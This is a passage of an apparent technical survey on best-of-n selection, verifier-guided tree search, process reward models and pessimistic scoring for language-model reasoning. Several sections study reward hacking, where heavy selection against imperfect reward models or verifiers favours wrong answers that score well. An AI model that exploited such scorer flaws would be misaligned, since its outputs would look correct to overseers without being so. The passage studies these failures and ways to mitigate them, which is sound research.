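| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| RM-RB2, 8 billion | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

These problems were chosen because accuracy on them fell, so the fall itself is unsurprising, and the experiment's design partly explains why it is so steep. With 8,192 draws from a pool of 10,000, the same top-scoring answer wins most of the time, so accuracy on each problem depends heavily on whether that answer is right. The averages over all problems better reflect what a user would notice, and they show slow improvement.

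The researchers also tested a rule for stopping early. It fits two normal curves to the scores seen so far, treats the higher curve as the scores of correct answers, and stops once the number of samples passes the estimated *n*\*. It doesn't need labels showing which answers are correct. At the largest budget, the rule used 21% to 32% fewer samples and changed overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. In the hacking cases, it recovered only part of the lost accuracy. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model, for example, accuracy was 7.9% with the rule and 3.7% without it.

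Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models to see how much useful selection a given amount of training data supports. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. In their theoretical model, where true quality has standard deviation σ, the gain from selection is at most

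$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the fraction of compared answers that are relevant to a new prompt. Once *K* exceeds the second term, further selection can't raise the limit. Since *K* is about ln *n* − 1, the useful *n* grows roughly in proportion to *M*. The limit grows very slowly, since doubling it requires raising *M* to about its fourth power.

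In the experiments, the highest gain from best-of-*n* did grow roughly with √(ln *M*), even when noise had flipped a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, growth with ln *M* fitted the results about equally well. Aouad and colleagues report these peaks but not how far quality falls as *n* increases further, so their results don't show how much harm too much selection does.

In Iyengar's measurements, eight language models judged answers to MATH-500, a set of maths problems. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of right answers but also 51% of wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine calls didn't help, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and using nine calls instead of one raised the success rate by 4.8 points with 64 samples. The best way to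 select an answer also differed between the two sets. Choosing the answer with the highest score from Weaver, which combines many imperfect verifiers, was right 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500 but only about 43% of the time on GPQA, less often than selecting with a single judge call.

A checker's error rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of wrong programs from GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding, because a stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs. Similarly, with a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the pass mark for each Llama model so that 90% of its right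 answers passed. A fixed set of unit tests has no pass mark to reset, so a stronger model may need better tests.

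## Tree search over reasoning steps

Best-of-*n* sampling takes one maximum over finished answers, while a tree search over a language model's reasoning takes one after every step. The search samples several possible next steps, scores each partial solution with a verifier, drops the low scorers and continues from the rest. This can save a lot of computation, because when the verifier catches a mistake in line two, the model doesn't generate ten more lines from it. But the search also compares far more scores, which creates more opportunities for the reward hacking seen in one-shot selection, and it can drop a good solution long before the answer appears.

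The verifier is usually a process reward model, which scores a solution after each step. The source of its training labels affects how optimistic its scores are.

### Labelling steps by rollouts

Training a process reward model takes a very large number of steps marked good or bad, and human markers are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, borrowed an idea from Monte Carlo tree search and judged each step by what follows from it. A language model called the *completer* writes *N* endings from the step, and a program compares their final answers with the known one. If *K* of the endings are right, the step gets one of two labels:

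$$y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } K \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } K = 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{K}{N}$$

A rollout returns 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the soft label is the mean of these returns and the hard label is their maximum.

The maximum is less misleading for a reasoning step than for a slide in 2048, because a reasoning tree has no chance nodes. If one rollout from a step succeeded, the step can lead to the right answer, although the step itself may still be wrong.

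*Math-Shepherd* contains an example, apparently by accident. A Hungarian exam question describes an arithmetic sequence that starts at 18 and whose first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The solution the verifier picked from 256 gives the six-term sum as 108 + 30*d*, at least as the paper prints it, where *d* is the difference between neighbouring terms. The correct sum is 108 + 15*d*. If the next line gets the seven-term sum by adding the seventh term, 18 + 6*d*, the error cancels when the two sums are set equal. This leaves 18 + 6*d* = 0, which gives the correct answer, *d* = −3. The verifier gave the faulty step a score of 0.85.

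Hard labels mark such steps as good more often when more rollouts are used. If each rollout from a wrong step has a 5% chance of reaching the right answer, the hard label marks the step as good 19% of the time with 4 rollouts, 34% with 8 and 96% with 64. *Math-Shepherd* reports signs of this in 160 steps labelled by hand. With its strongest completer, the hard labels were 86% accurate at 4 rollouts and became less accurate with more, which the paper attributes to false positives. The soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as the number of rollouts grew. Verifiers trained on the two kinds of label still performed about equally well.

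Rollouts can also underrate good steps. If the completer finishes a hard problem correctly only 10% of the time, all eight rollouts from a good step will fail 43% of the time, and the step gets a 0. *SCAN*, a study of noise in these labels, found some that were too high and some that were too low.

*K*/*N* is also a rough estimate when *N* is 8. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a verifier to predict a distribution over the success probability, with a mean and a concentration. The training objective rewards the verifier for making the observed *K* likely, not for matching *K*/*N* exactly. A search can then distinguish a confident estimate of 0.5 from an uncertain one. This addresses sampling noise, but a wrong step can still score well if the completer usually recovers from it.

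### Rollouts, judges and human markers

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 7-billion-parameter verifiers trained on steps labelled by rollouts, by a larger language model acting as a judge, or by people. It tests them on best-of-8 selection across seven maths benchmarks and on ProcessBench, where the verifier has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score is high only if the verifier does well on both faulty and sound solutions.

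| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders. Best-of-8 gives full credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning, so it doesn't penalize a verifier for missing the bad reasoning. On ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, a verifier trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels located the error 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for one trained on human labels. On Best-of-8, none of the three verifiers beat choosing the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

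Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on rollout labels produces something closer to a value function, which predicts how a solution will end, than a check on the current step. This is a defect if someone intends to rely on the reasoning, but not obviously one for a search that only needs right answers. They note that value models suit search particularly well.

They also varied how many of eight rollouts had to succeed before a step counted as good. Requiring only one success worked best on both tests, and performance fell as the threshold rose. This is probably because stricter thresholds mostly reject correct steps in hard problems. If the completer succeeds 10% of the time from a correct step, at least one of eight rollouts succeeds 57% of the time, but at least four succeed only 0.5% of the time. A threshold of four would therefore mark almost every such step as wrong.

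So if rollouts are the only evidence, the maximum can be the best yes-or-no label available. Adding other kinds of evidence helps further. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the judge and the rollouts agreed on where the error was, about 40% of the data. On ProcessBench, a verifier trained on this subset did far better than one trained on rollout labels and roughly as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. After this filtering, hard labels worked clearly better than soft ones.

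### From step scores to a path score

A verifier gives one score per step, but the search has to rank whole paths. For the exam question, *Math-Shepherd* prints four step scores from a solution with the right answer (0.99, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.93) and four from a solution with a wrong answer (0.99, 0.53, 0.38 and 0.38). A verifier that scored only complete solutions gave the wrong solution 0.84 and the right one 0.73. The table applies four aggregation rules to the printed step scores and to an invented path (0.99, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.97) in which one step scores low and the later ones score high.

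| Rule | Right answer | Wrong answer | Invented path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Mean | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Last step | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.97 |

All four rules rank the right answer above the wrong one, but the last-step rule ranks the invented path above both. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given the steps before it, the product is the probability that the whole path is correct, and one doubtful step should give the path a low score. If each score is the probability of ending with the right answer, multiplying them counts the same doubt several times. In that case, the last score should be used alone because it takes the most text into account.

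Zhang and colleagues make this argument and report that the last step works best for verifiers trained on rollouts, while the minimum and the product work better for other verifiers. But the effect isn't uniform. For the original *Math-Shepherd* verifier, best-of-8 accuracy was 64.1% with the last step, 64.2% with the product and 64.5% with the minimum, the rule *Math-Shepherd* used.

The product also favours short solutions. With a score of 0.95 at every step, it is 0.66 after eight steps and 0.36 after twenty. The mean can stay high even when one step scores very low. Nineteen steps at 0.95 and one at 0.05 average 0.905, the same as the right-answer solution in the table.

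Taking the minimum of noisy scores biases the result downward, just as maximisation bias pushes a maximum upward. If every step has the same true score and independent normal noise, the lowest of four scores is on average 1.03 standard deviations too low, and the lowest of twenty is 1.87 too low. A search that scores each path by its lowest step score and then picks the highest-scoring path has both biases, and they only partly cancel.

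In practice, the minimum score may not measure the quality of the intermediate steps. For several open verifiers, Zhang and colleagues found that more than 40% of solutions had their lowest score at the final step, which usually contains the answer.

### Pruning good paths

The most thorough evidence on pruning comes from *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025), which compared beam search with repeated sampling, where the model writes each solution independently from start to finish. The paper tested Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and the harder MATH. Its beam search kept *b* partial solutions, generated eight next steps for each, and kept the best *b* of the results.

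The experiments used two kinds of verifier, a value model that predicts the chance of a correct final answer and a process reward model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data. They compared solve coverage at the same number of finished solutions for both methods. This favors the search, which generates roughly eight times as much text to produce those solutions.

Search had much higher coverage than repeated sampling with one finished solution, but much lower coverage with 32. The table gives search's lead in percentage points for DeepSeekMath on MATH.

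| Difficulty | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

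The value-guided search fell furthest behind on the hardest problems, where search should be worth the compute because repeated sampling rarely solves them in a few tries. The process reward model did even worse, which Yu and colleagues suggest may be because its training data were noisy and lacked some labels.

For example, suppose a language model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, so 32 independent attempts include a right answer 97% of the time. Suppose also that a ten-step search on the same problem always has a good candidate to choose from, and keeps one with probability 95% at each step. The search succeeds 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time, and nine independent attempts are already more likely to include a right answer. The search can't return to a path it has pruned, whereas a failed independent attempt doesn't affect the next one.

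Considering more candidates at each step doesn't necessarily help. When Yu and colleagues fixed *b* at 8 and raised the number of candidates, coverage did not improve and sometimes fell. Suppose 1% of candidates are good, and the verifier rates 5% of candidates, all of them bad, above every good one. If the search keeps the top eight, at least one good candidate survives 27% of the time with 32 candidates, 47% with 64 and 50% with 128, but only 5% with 256, because there are then about 13 overrated candidates on average, more than enough to fill all eight places.

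Yu and colleagues examined failed value-guided searches that kept eight of 64 candidates. In 77% to 89% of these failures, depending on the model and the problems, the candidates included at least one valid path, but the search discarded every valid one. In the rest, the language model did not produce a valid path. Failures were most common where valid paths were scarce.

The percentages probably overstate what better pruning could save. Yu and colleagues counted a path as valid if any of 4 rollouts (16 on MATH) reached the right answer, the same criterion as the hard label. Some of those paths would have had only a small chance of success even if the search had kept them.

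Coverage also matches the accuracy a user sees only if an exact checker chooses the answer. When Zhang and colleagues measured final accuracy, search and sampling were about equally accurate. Picking the best of eight candidates at every step with their 72-billion-parameter process reward model gave the right answer 66.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% for ordinary best-of-8 with a similarly sized model that scores whole solutions.

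### Spreading choices over doubt

As one remedy, Yu and colleagues relied less on the verifier, sampling candidates with probability proportional to *e* raised to the score divided by a temperature. At a temperature of 10, a candidate with a score of 1 is only 11% more likely to be picked than one with a score of 0, so sampling is nearly uniform. This still kept a valid path more often than the value model's ranking did, by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 on the level 5 problems absent from training. These gains are for single selections, not solved problems, but they suggest that the ranking is a poor way to choose candidates.

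Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, followed this up with randomness that depends on the verifier's uncertainty. Their value model has ten output layers on a shared network. Each layer includes a fixed random component that it learns to cancel during training, so the outputs disagree more on unfamiliar reasoning. The search chooses paths by *Thompson sampling*. It draws a random combination of the outputs, scores every candidate with it and takes the highest, then repeats this until it has enough different paths.

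Suppose one candidate has a mean score of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another has a mean of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.20. A search that ranks candidates by their mean, or by the mean minus one standard deviation, always takes the first. A search that ranks them by the mean plus one standard deviation always takes the second. If the scores are normal and independent, Thompson sampling takes the second 31% of the time, so it divides its choices between the two without applying a fixed penalty or bonus for uncertainty.

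This is how the three approaches compared in solve coverage on GSM8K, with Mistral 7B:

| Finished solutions | Repeated sampling | Ordinary value model | Uncertainty-aware value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

Spreading the choices lowers accuracy when only one solution is returned, but raises it when there are more. At 16 solutions, however, it only matches repeated sampling, which generates far less text. On MATH, where the value model is weaker, Yu and colleagues report that knowing the model's uncertainty helped little.

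They also tried ranking candidates by the mean plus the standard deviation, which did worse than ignoring uncertainty. Such a bonus works in UCB1 because an overrated slot machine's score falls after a few more plays. A beam search can't correct its choices this way because it never returns to the candidates it dropped. The comparison didn't test subtracting the standard deviation.

### Scoring doubtful steps again

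*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) runs the verifier several times on the same step with *dropout*, which switches off a random part of the network on each run. It uses the variance of the scores to measure how unfamiliar the step is. In one search on a MATH problem, a step with a calculation error scored 0.85 with a variance of 0.032, and a correct step scored 0.76 with a variance of 0.001.

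Their theoretical argument compares two searches of *T* steps. At each step, with probability ε, the candidates include an unfamiliar one. The ordinary search then chooses wrongly with probability at least ρ, and every wrong choice lowers the chance of success by at least Δ. The total loss is at least

$$T\,\varepsilon\,\rho\,\Delta$$

which grows in proportion to the number of steps. The second search averages *Kₜ* dropout scores for every candidate at step *t* and adds a bonus of √(2 ln *t* / *Kₜ*). If *Kₜ* grows at least in proportion to *t*, the loss is at most of order

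$$\varepsilon\sqrt{T \ln T}$$

which grows more slowly.

The result assumes that the verifier's scores are right on average across the dropout runs. Repeated scoring then removes the error, but it wouldn't if every run overrated the same step. The bonus is the same for every candidate at a given step, so it can't change their ranking, and all the benefit comes from the averaging. The bound is also loose. With ten steps, ε = 0.3 and *Kₜ* = *t*, its main term allows a loss of 4.2 in a success probability that can't exceed 1.

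A bonus that grew with uncertainty would have widened the faulty step's lead in the MATH example. Adding one standard deviation to each step's score gives 1.03 for the faulty step and 0.79 for the correct one. Subtracting it instead gives 0.67 and 0.73, which ranks the correct step first.

The working algorithm is more selective than the theory. It scores all candidates a few times and marks those with a large spread as doubtful. It then re-scores only the doubtful candidates that might rival the best of the others, and gives more child nodes to candidates with higher average scores. The repeated scoring adds fairly little time, because writing one reasoning step takes as long as about 18 dropout runs. A second version trains a small controller to adjust the budgets and thresholds during the search.

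Song and colleagues report that their method is more accurate on MATH-500 than best-of-*n*, beam search and several newer methods using the same total computation, at budgets from 4 to 256 paths. The controller improved on the fixed rules in most settings. The best dropout rate was about 0.10 for one verifier and 0.07 for another, so the uncertainty measure needs tuning.

In *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) instead used the computation to run separate verifiers and averaged their scores. They had noticed that correct solutions to the same problem often got very different scores, which made the search jump between branches and leave good ones unfinished. They also trained the verifiers differently to make their scores less noisy, and merged steps with the same meaning, such as "3 + 4 = 7" and "4 + 3 = 7". On GSM8K, these changes raised the accuracy of a best-first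 search from 82.4% to 85.2% and cut its output per problem from 2,470 tokens (word fragments) to 870. Most of the accuracy gain came from the less noisy scores, and most of the reduction in tokens came from the merging.

Two other papers take a cautious approach. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) treats step scores as uncertain and has the search allow for plausible errors in them. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) makes the scores themselves conservative, and reports better step scores and better selection on problems that combine text with images. Park and colleagues similarly calibrated a step scorer to a low quantile, but used it to set the number of samples, not to prune.

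### Budgets from disagreement among siblings

A verifier's uncertainty differs from the language model's own. If the model writes four candidate steps that all amount to the same thing, exploring all four mostly wastes compute. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, found that candidates are usually this similar. They converted continuations from the same partial solution into vectors that represent meaning, and most pairs had a similarity above 0.95, where 1 means identical.

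The method measures how much sibling steps differ before the search expands them. It keeps the full budget if they differ a lot. If they are very similar, it keeps the two best of the four and generates two next steps for each instead of four, which reduces 16 expansions to four. The verifier's score still determines which steps are kept, and the difference between siblings affects only how many.

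The table shows results on MATH-500.

| Language model and search | Thousands of tokens, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Monte Carlo tree search, scored by model confidence | 134.5 → 14.1 | 88% → 89% |
| Qwen3-32B, Monte Carlo tree search, process reward model | 27.8 → 18.1 | 84% → 84% |
| GPT-4o, beam search, process reward model | 38.0 → 22.8 | 68% → 67% |
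| Llama 3.1 8B, beam search, process reward model | 8.1 → 7.3 | 59.3% → 58.0% |

The 90% saving in the first row is unusually large, partly because the original search was so wasteful. Savings were more typically between 10% and 50%. With beam search on the Llama model, accuracy did not rise on any of the three maths benchmarks and fell by up to 2.2 points. But Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 64% to 72% on a set of general reasoning questions.

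This method does not protect against an overrated step. Four siblings can agree because they all repeat the same mistake, and the search will then explore less at the point where an alternative is most needed.

### External search in 2026

All these methods run an external search on a fixed language model. Leading models now do much of this searching within one long chain of reasoning, where they try ideas, check them and sometimes abandon them. OpenAI showed in 2024 with its o1 models that letting a model write longer chains improves its results in maths. No verifier prunes such a chain, and abandoned ideas stay in the text, so the model can return to them.

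Step scorers do not suit these chains well. A chain that tries a wrong idea and then drops it contains wrong steps, so taking the minimum or product of its step scores would penalise it even though it corrected the error. Using the last step's score is more natural, but the search then makes less use of the step-by-step checking that was the reason to use a process reward model.

External search also uses many more tokens for a small gain in accuracy. In the experiments of Wang, Song and colleagues on MATH, sampling complete solutions and taking a vote weighted by the verifier's scores solved 37.2% of problems, using 2,440 tokens per problem. Monte Carlo tree search solved 37.4% with 59,000 tokens per problem. Their improved version of the tree search solved 40.0% with 22,900, still more than nine times as many as the vote used.

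The August 2026 survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* names computation and the quality of the reward model as the two main bottlenecks. The computational overhead is worse with strong models, which often overthink simple questions, and automatic step labels are still limited to narrow domains such as maths. The survey describes general-purpose reasoning with tree search as a goal not yet achieved. It also describes how developers can run the search during training and teach the base model to imitate the results, which moves the extra computation to training instead of repeating it for every question. However, if a flawed verifier chose the paths, the model will learn the verifier's errors too.

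External search therefore has a supporting role. It can improve the results of a small or fixed model when computation allows only a few finished solutions, as in the single-solution results of Yu and colleagues, and it can produce training data. When there is an exact checker and enough computation for many attempts, it has to beat independent sampling. The experiments described here used models such as Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, which are well behind the best of late 2026, and did not test whether external search still improves a leading model that already reasons at length.

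## Pessimistic scoring

In Song and colleagues' MATH example, the verifier gave a faulty step a higher but less certain score than a correct one. Subtracting the uncertainty put the correct step first, while adding it widened the faulty step's lead. A score that subtracts doubt is a *lower confidence bound*, and one that adds it is an *upper confidence bound*:

$$\text{lower} = \hat{Q} - \beta\sigma \qquad\qquad \text{upper} = \hat{Q} + \beta\sigma$$

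Here *Q̂* is the estimate, σ is its uncertainty, and β is the weight given to that uncertainty. Suppose action A has an estimate of 10 with σ = 1, and action B has an estimate of 11 with σ = 4. At β = 1, the upper bounds are 11 for A and 15 for B, so an optimistic planner chooses B. The lower bounds are 9 and 7, so a pessimistic planner chooses A.

σ measures doubt about the estimate, not variation in the outcome. If an action pays 0 or 20 on the toss of a fair coin and the planner knows this, σ is 0 and both bounds are 10. Only a risk-averse planner would mark the action down.

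### When doubt should count against an action

UCB1 adds uncertainty and works well. The case for doing the opposite in a planner rests on four premises.

Choosing the action with the highest estimate favours overrated actions, especially unfamiliar ones. With one familiar action and ten unfamiliar, worthless ones, this rule picked a worthless one 82% of the time. Subtracting one standard deviation from each unfamiliar action's estimate reduced this to 21%, and subtracting two reduced it to 1.3%. A planner with a single unfamiliar action and an unbiased estimate of it has no reason to subtract anything.

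Real trials correct overestimates but not underestimates, because an agent takes an action it overrates and sees the poor result, but never takes one it underrates. Favouring uncertain actions can therefore help when the agent can use what it learns in later decisions. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 5, while B always gives 2 or always gives 8, with equal probability. For a single decision, both give 5 on average. Over 100 decisions, an agent that tries B once, then keeps it if the reward is 8 and switches to A otherwise, collects 648.5 on average, compared with 500 for always taking A.

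A search on a fixed learned model provides no such correction, because every simulated visit repeats the model's mistakes.

Finally, the agent takes the action with the best score and bears any loss that results. If it acts only once, or can't learn from the result, choosing an overrated action gives it no useful information to offset the loss, so uncertainty should lower an action's score. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues this for offline learning, where optimism leads to policies that confidently choose actions the data barely cover.

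The conclusion changes when a premise fails, as it does for an agent in training, which learns from its choices. A program with an exact proof checker can also use some computation to test a doubtful proof, so it doesn't need to lower the proof's score for being unusual.

### What a lower bound guarantees

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives a short proof of what pessimism achieves. Suppose the true value μ of every action lies above its lower bound *L*. Let *a*\* be the best action and *â* the one with the highest lower bound. Then

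$$\mu(a^*) - \mu(\hat a) \;\le\; \mu(a^*) - L(\hat a) \;\le\; \mu(a^*) - L(a^*)$$

The first step holds because *â* is worth at least its lower bound, and the second because no action has a higher lower bound than *â*. The loss is at most the gap between the best action's value and its lower bound, however uncertain the estimates for the other actions are. If the estimate for the best action is also uncertain, the same proof works with any good action that has a more certain estimate in its place.

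A deterministic tree with four actions at each of ten steps has about a million paths, and no dataset of realistic size covers them all well. A planner that takes its estimates at face value needs good data on every path, because it may choose any path whose value is overestimated. Pessimistic scoring reduces this requirement to the one path the planner is meant to match.

*Pessimistic value iteration*, an algorithm by Jin, Yang and Wang, applies the idea at every step by subtracting a penalty Γ inside the Bellman backup:

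$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat{V}(s') - \Gamma(s,a)$$

The hats mark estimates from data. Doubt about one transition lowers the score of every plan that depends on it.

The guarantee doesn't make pessimism the best rule everywhere. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reports that, for one-step choices from fixed data, choosing by the estimate, the upper bound or the lower bound each gives the best possible worst-case guarantee. Pessimism does better when the data often include good actions, but optimism can do better when good actions are rare in the data, because their values are then uncertain. The argument for pessimism is therefore stronger for a model trained on skilled play than for one trained on random play.

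### Carrying uncertainty up a tree

AlphaZero and MuZero search with networks trained on limited data, but their trees don't record which estimates are unreliable. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) adds a record of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that more data would remove.

When the search adds a node, it stores a variance for the predicted reward and another for the predicted value. The backup then computes a variance for the whole simulated return. For *T* steps,

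$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{return}) = \sum_{j=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{2j}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r_j) + \gamma^{2T}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat v)$$

With no discounting and independent errors, the sum of two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and a final value with a standard deviation of 3 has a variance of 1 + 1 + 9 = 11, or a standard deviation of about 3.3. If the errors might be positively correlated, adding the standard deviations gives an upper limit of 5.

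An action's value is the average of many such returns. The same networks produce all of them, so their errors may be correlated. Oren and colleagues therefore use the average of the returns' standard deviations as the uncertainty of the action's value. This is the largest standard deviation the value could have, because the covariance of two returns can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. For 100 returns with standard deviations of 2, it gives 2, whereas assuming independence would give 0.2.

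The search selects actions by the sum of their value, β times this uncertainty, and the usual exploration bonus. The exploration bonus shrinks as simulated visits accumulate, but the uncertainty term shrinks only with real data.

Oren and colleagues add the uncertainty so that the agent explores during training. Rewards in their tasks are so rare that the agent must deliberately go where its model is unreliable. The agent carries out the chosen action and retrains on the result, which corrects estimates that were too optimistic. When they test the trained agent, they set β to zero.

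One task was to write programs in Subleq, a language with a single instruction, and the agent earned a reward only for a working program. The harder of two problems was to output the input unchanged. Its shortest known solution has six parts with 16 options each, or about 16 million combinations. AlphaZero with the uncertainty bonus found a correct program with far fewer samples than ordinary AlphaZero.

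The other task, Deep Sea, is a grid where the agent moves down one row at a time, either left or right. The reward is in the bottom right corner, and every step towards it carries a small penalty. On a 50×50 grid, random play finds the reward about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. The new method solved the task. Ordinary AlphaZero failed at every size, except in one run on the smallest grid, where the starting data happened to include a success.

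Propagating uncertainty through the tree also worked better than using the same kind of bonus without searching over it. With MuZero's learned model, the version that did not search over the bonus solved the 40×40 grid in only two of five runs and never solved the 50×50 grid.

Oren and colleagues propose a negative β for offline learning, which would turn the bonus into a penalty, but their experiments test only exploration. For a learned transition model, they suggest treating everything after an unfamiliar step as maximally uncertain. With rewards of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, later values then have a standard deviation of 100. This approximation suits exploration better because the bonus draws the agent toward unfamiliar steps, while in offline learning the penalty would rule out almost every plan that includes one.

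### Measuring doubt

A lower bound protects the planner only if σ is large where the estimate is wrong.

An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights, and σ is the spread of their outputs. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the two value functions that many offline methods already train, so it adds little computation. If the two values are 10 and 14, the mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 2. At β = 1, the lower bound is 12 − 2 = 10, which is the smaller of the two values. The minimum over Chang and colleagues' ten value functions works in much the same way.

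Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistake. Suppose three reward models learned from comparisons in which the longer answer usually won. They score a padded wrong answer at 8.1, 8.2 and 8.3, and a short right answer at 7.4, 8.0 and 8.6. The wrong answer leads by 0.2 on the mean. Subtracting one standard deviation widens its lead to 0.6, because the models' shared bias toward length keeps their scores for the wrong answer close together. Training the models from different starting weights doesn't remove a bias in the data. *From Curiosity to Caution* cites a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

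The way the members learn can also link their errors. A value function learns partly from its own estimate of the next state's value, but in many ensembles all members learn from one shared estimate. *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) proves that this can turn the penalty into a bonus, so that the supposed lower bound is too high. In simple simulated problems, this happened for at least some actions in 221 runs. The remedy is to have each member learn from its own estimates. Chang and colleagues' ten value functions also learn from a shared estimate and still improved most of their results, so the flaw isn't inevitable.

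Dropout, which Song and colleagues used, compares repeated runs of a single network. All the runs share the same weights, so they tend to repeat any error that doesn't depend on a few parts of the network. The spread also needn't reflect how much data the network has seen. Take a single connection of weight *w* that dropout switches off with probability *p*, with the usual rescaling to keep the average at *w*. The standard deviation of its output is

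$$|w|\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

At *p* = 0.1 this is a third of *w*, whether ten examples or ten million determined the weight.

A third measure is the *prediction error of a network trained on familiar data*. The program trains this network to reproduce the output of a second, fixed network on typical inputs. A large error on a new input suggests that the input is unlike the training data. Exploring agents use this error as a bonus called *curiosity*. The error measures only how unfamiliar an answer is, and a scorer can be wrong about familiar answers and right about unfamiliar ones. The measure also fails if the trained network accurately reproduces the fixed network's output on unfamiliar inputs.

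Counting visits avoids training another network, but it requires deciding which states to treat as the same. In the Subleq task, one version counted complete states, and another counted only the program's example input and output. The second found a correct program much earlier because it did not treat a state as new when a change had no effect on the output.

### How scorer error limits selection

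Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how good a selected answer can be when the scorer is imperfect. They measure the scorer's error ε as the root-mean-square difference between its scores and the true rewards, over answers the base model typically writes. Selection moves away from those typical answers, so a second quantity matters. Let π₀ be the base model and π\* a better policy that the program hopes to match. The *coverage coefficient* is

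$$C = E_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The coefficient *C* is the ratio of the better policy's probability of giving an answer to the base model's, averaged over the better policy's answers. If the better policy gives only right answers, in the same relative proportions as the base model, and the base model is right with probability *p*, then *C* = 1/*p*. A base model that is right 1% of the time has a coefficient of 100.

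The two quantities combine because a small average error can hide a large error on rare answers. Suppose the scorer is off by 0.5 on 1% of answers and exact on the rest. Then ε² = 0.01 × 0.25, so ε is only 0.05. A policy that gives only those rare answers has *C* = 100 and meets an average error of 0.5, which is √100 × 0.05. In general, the average error that a policy meets is at most

$$\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$$

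Huang and colleagues prove that this limit is nearly unavoidable. For any selection method and any coefficient *C* of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a problem on which the method falls short of the better policy by at least ε√*C*/4, however much computation it uses. With *C* = 100 and ε = 0.05, the shortfall is at least 0.125.

Best-of-*n* does worse than this limit. With rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, its shortfall is at most about

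$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

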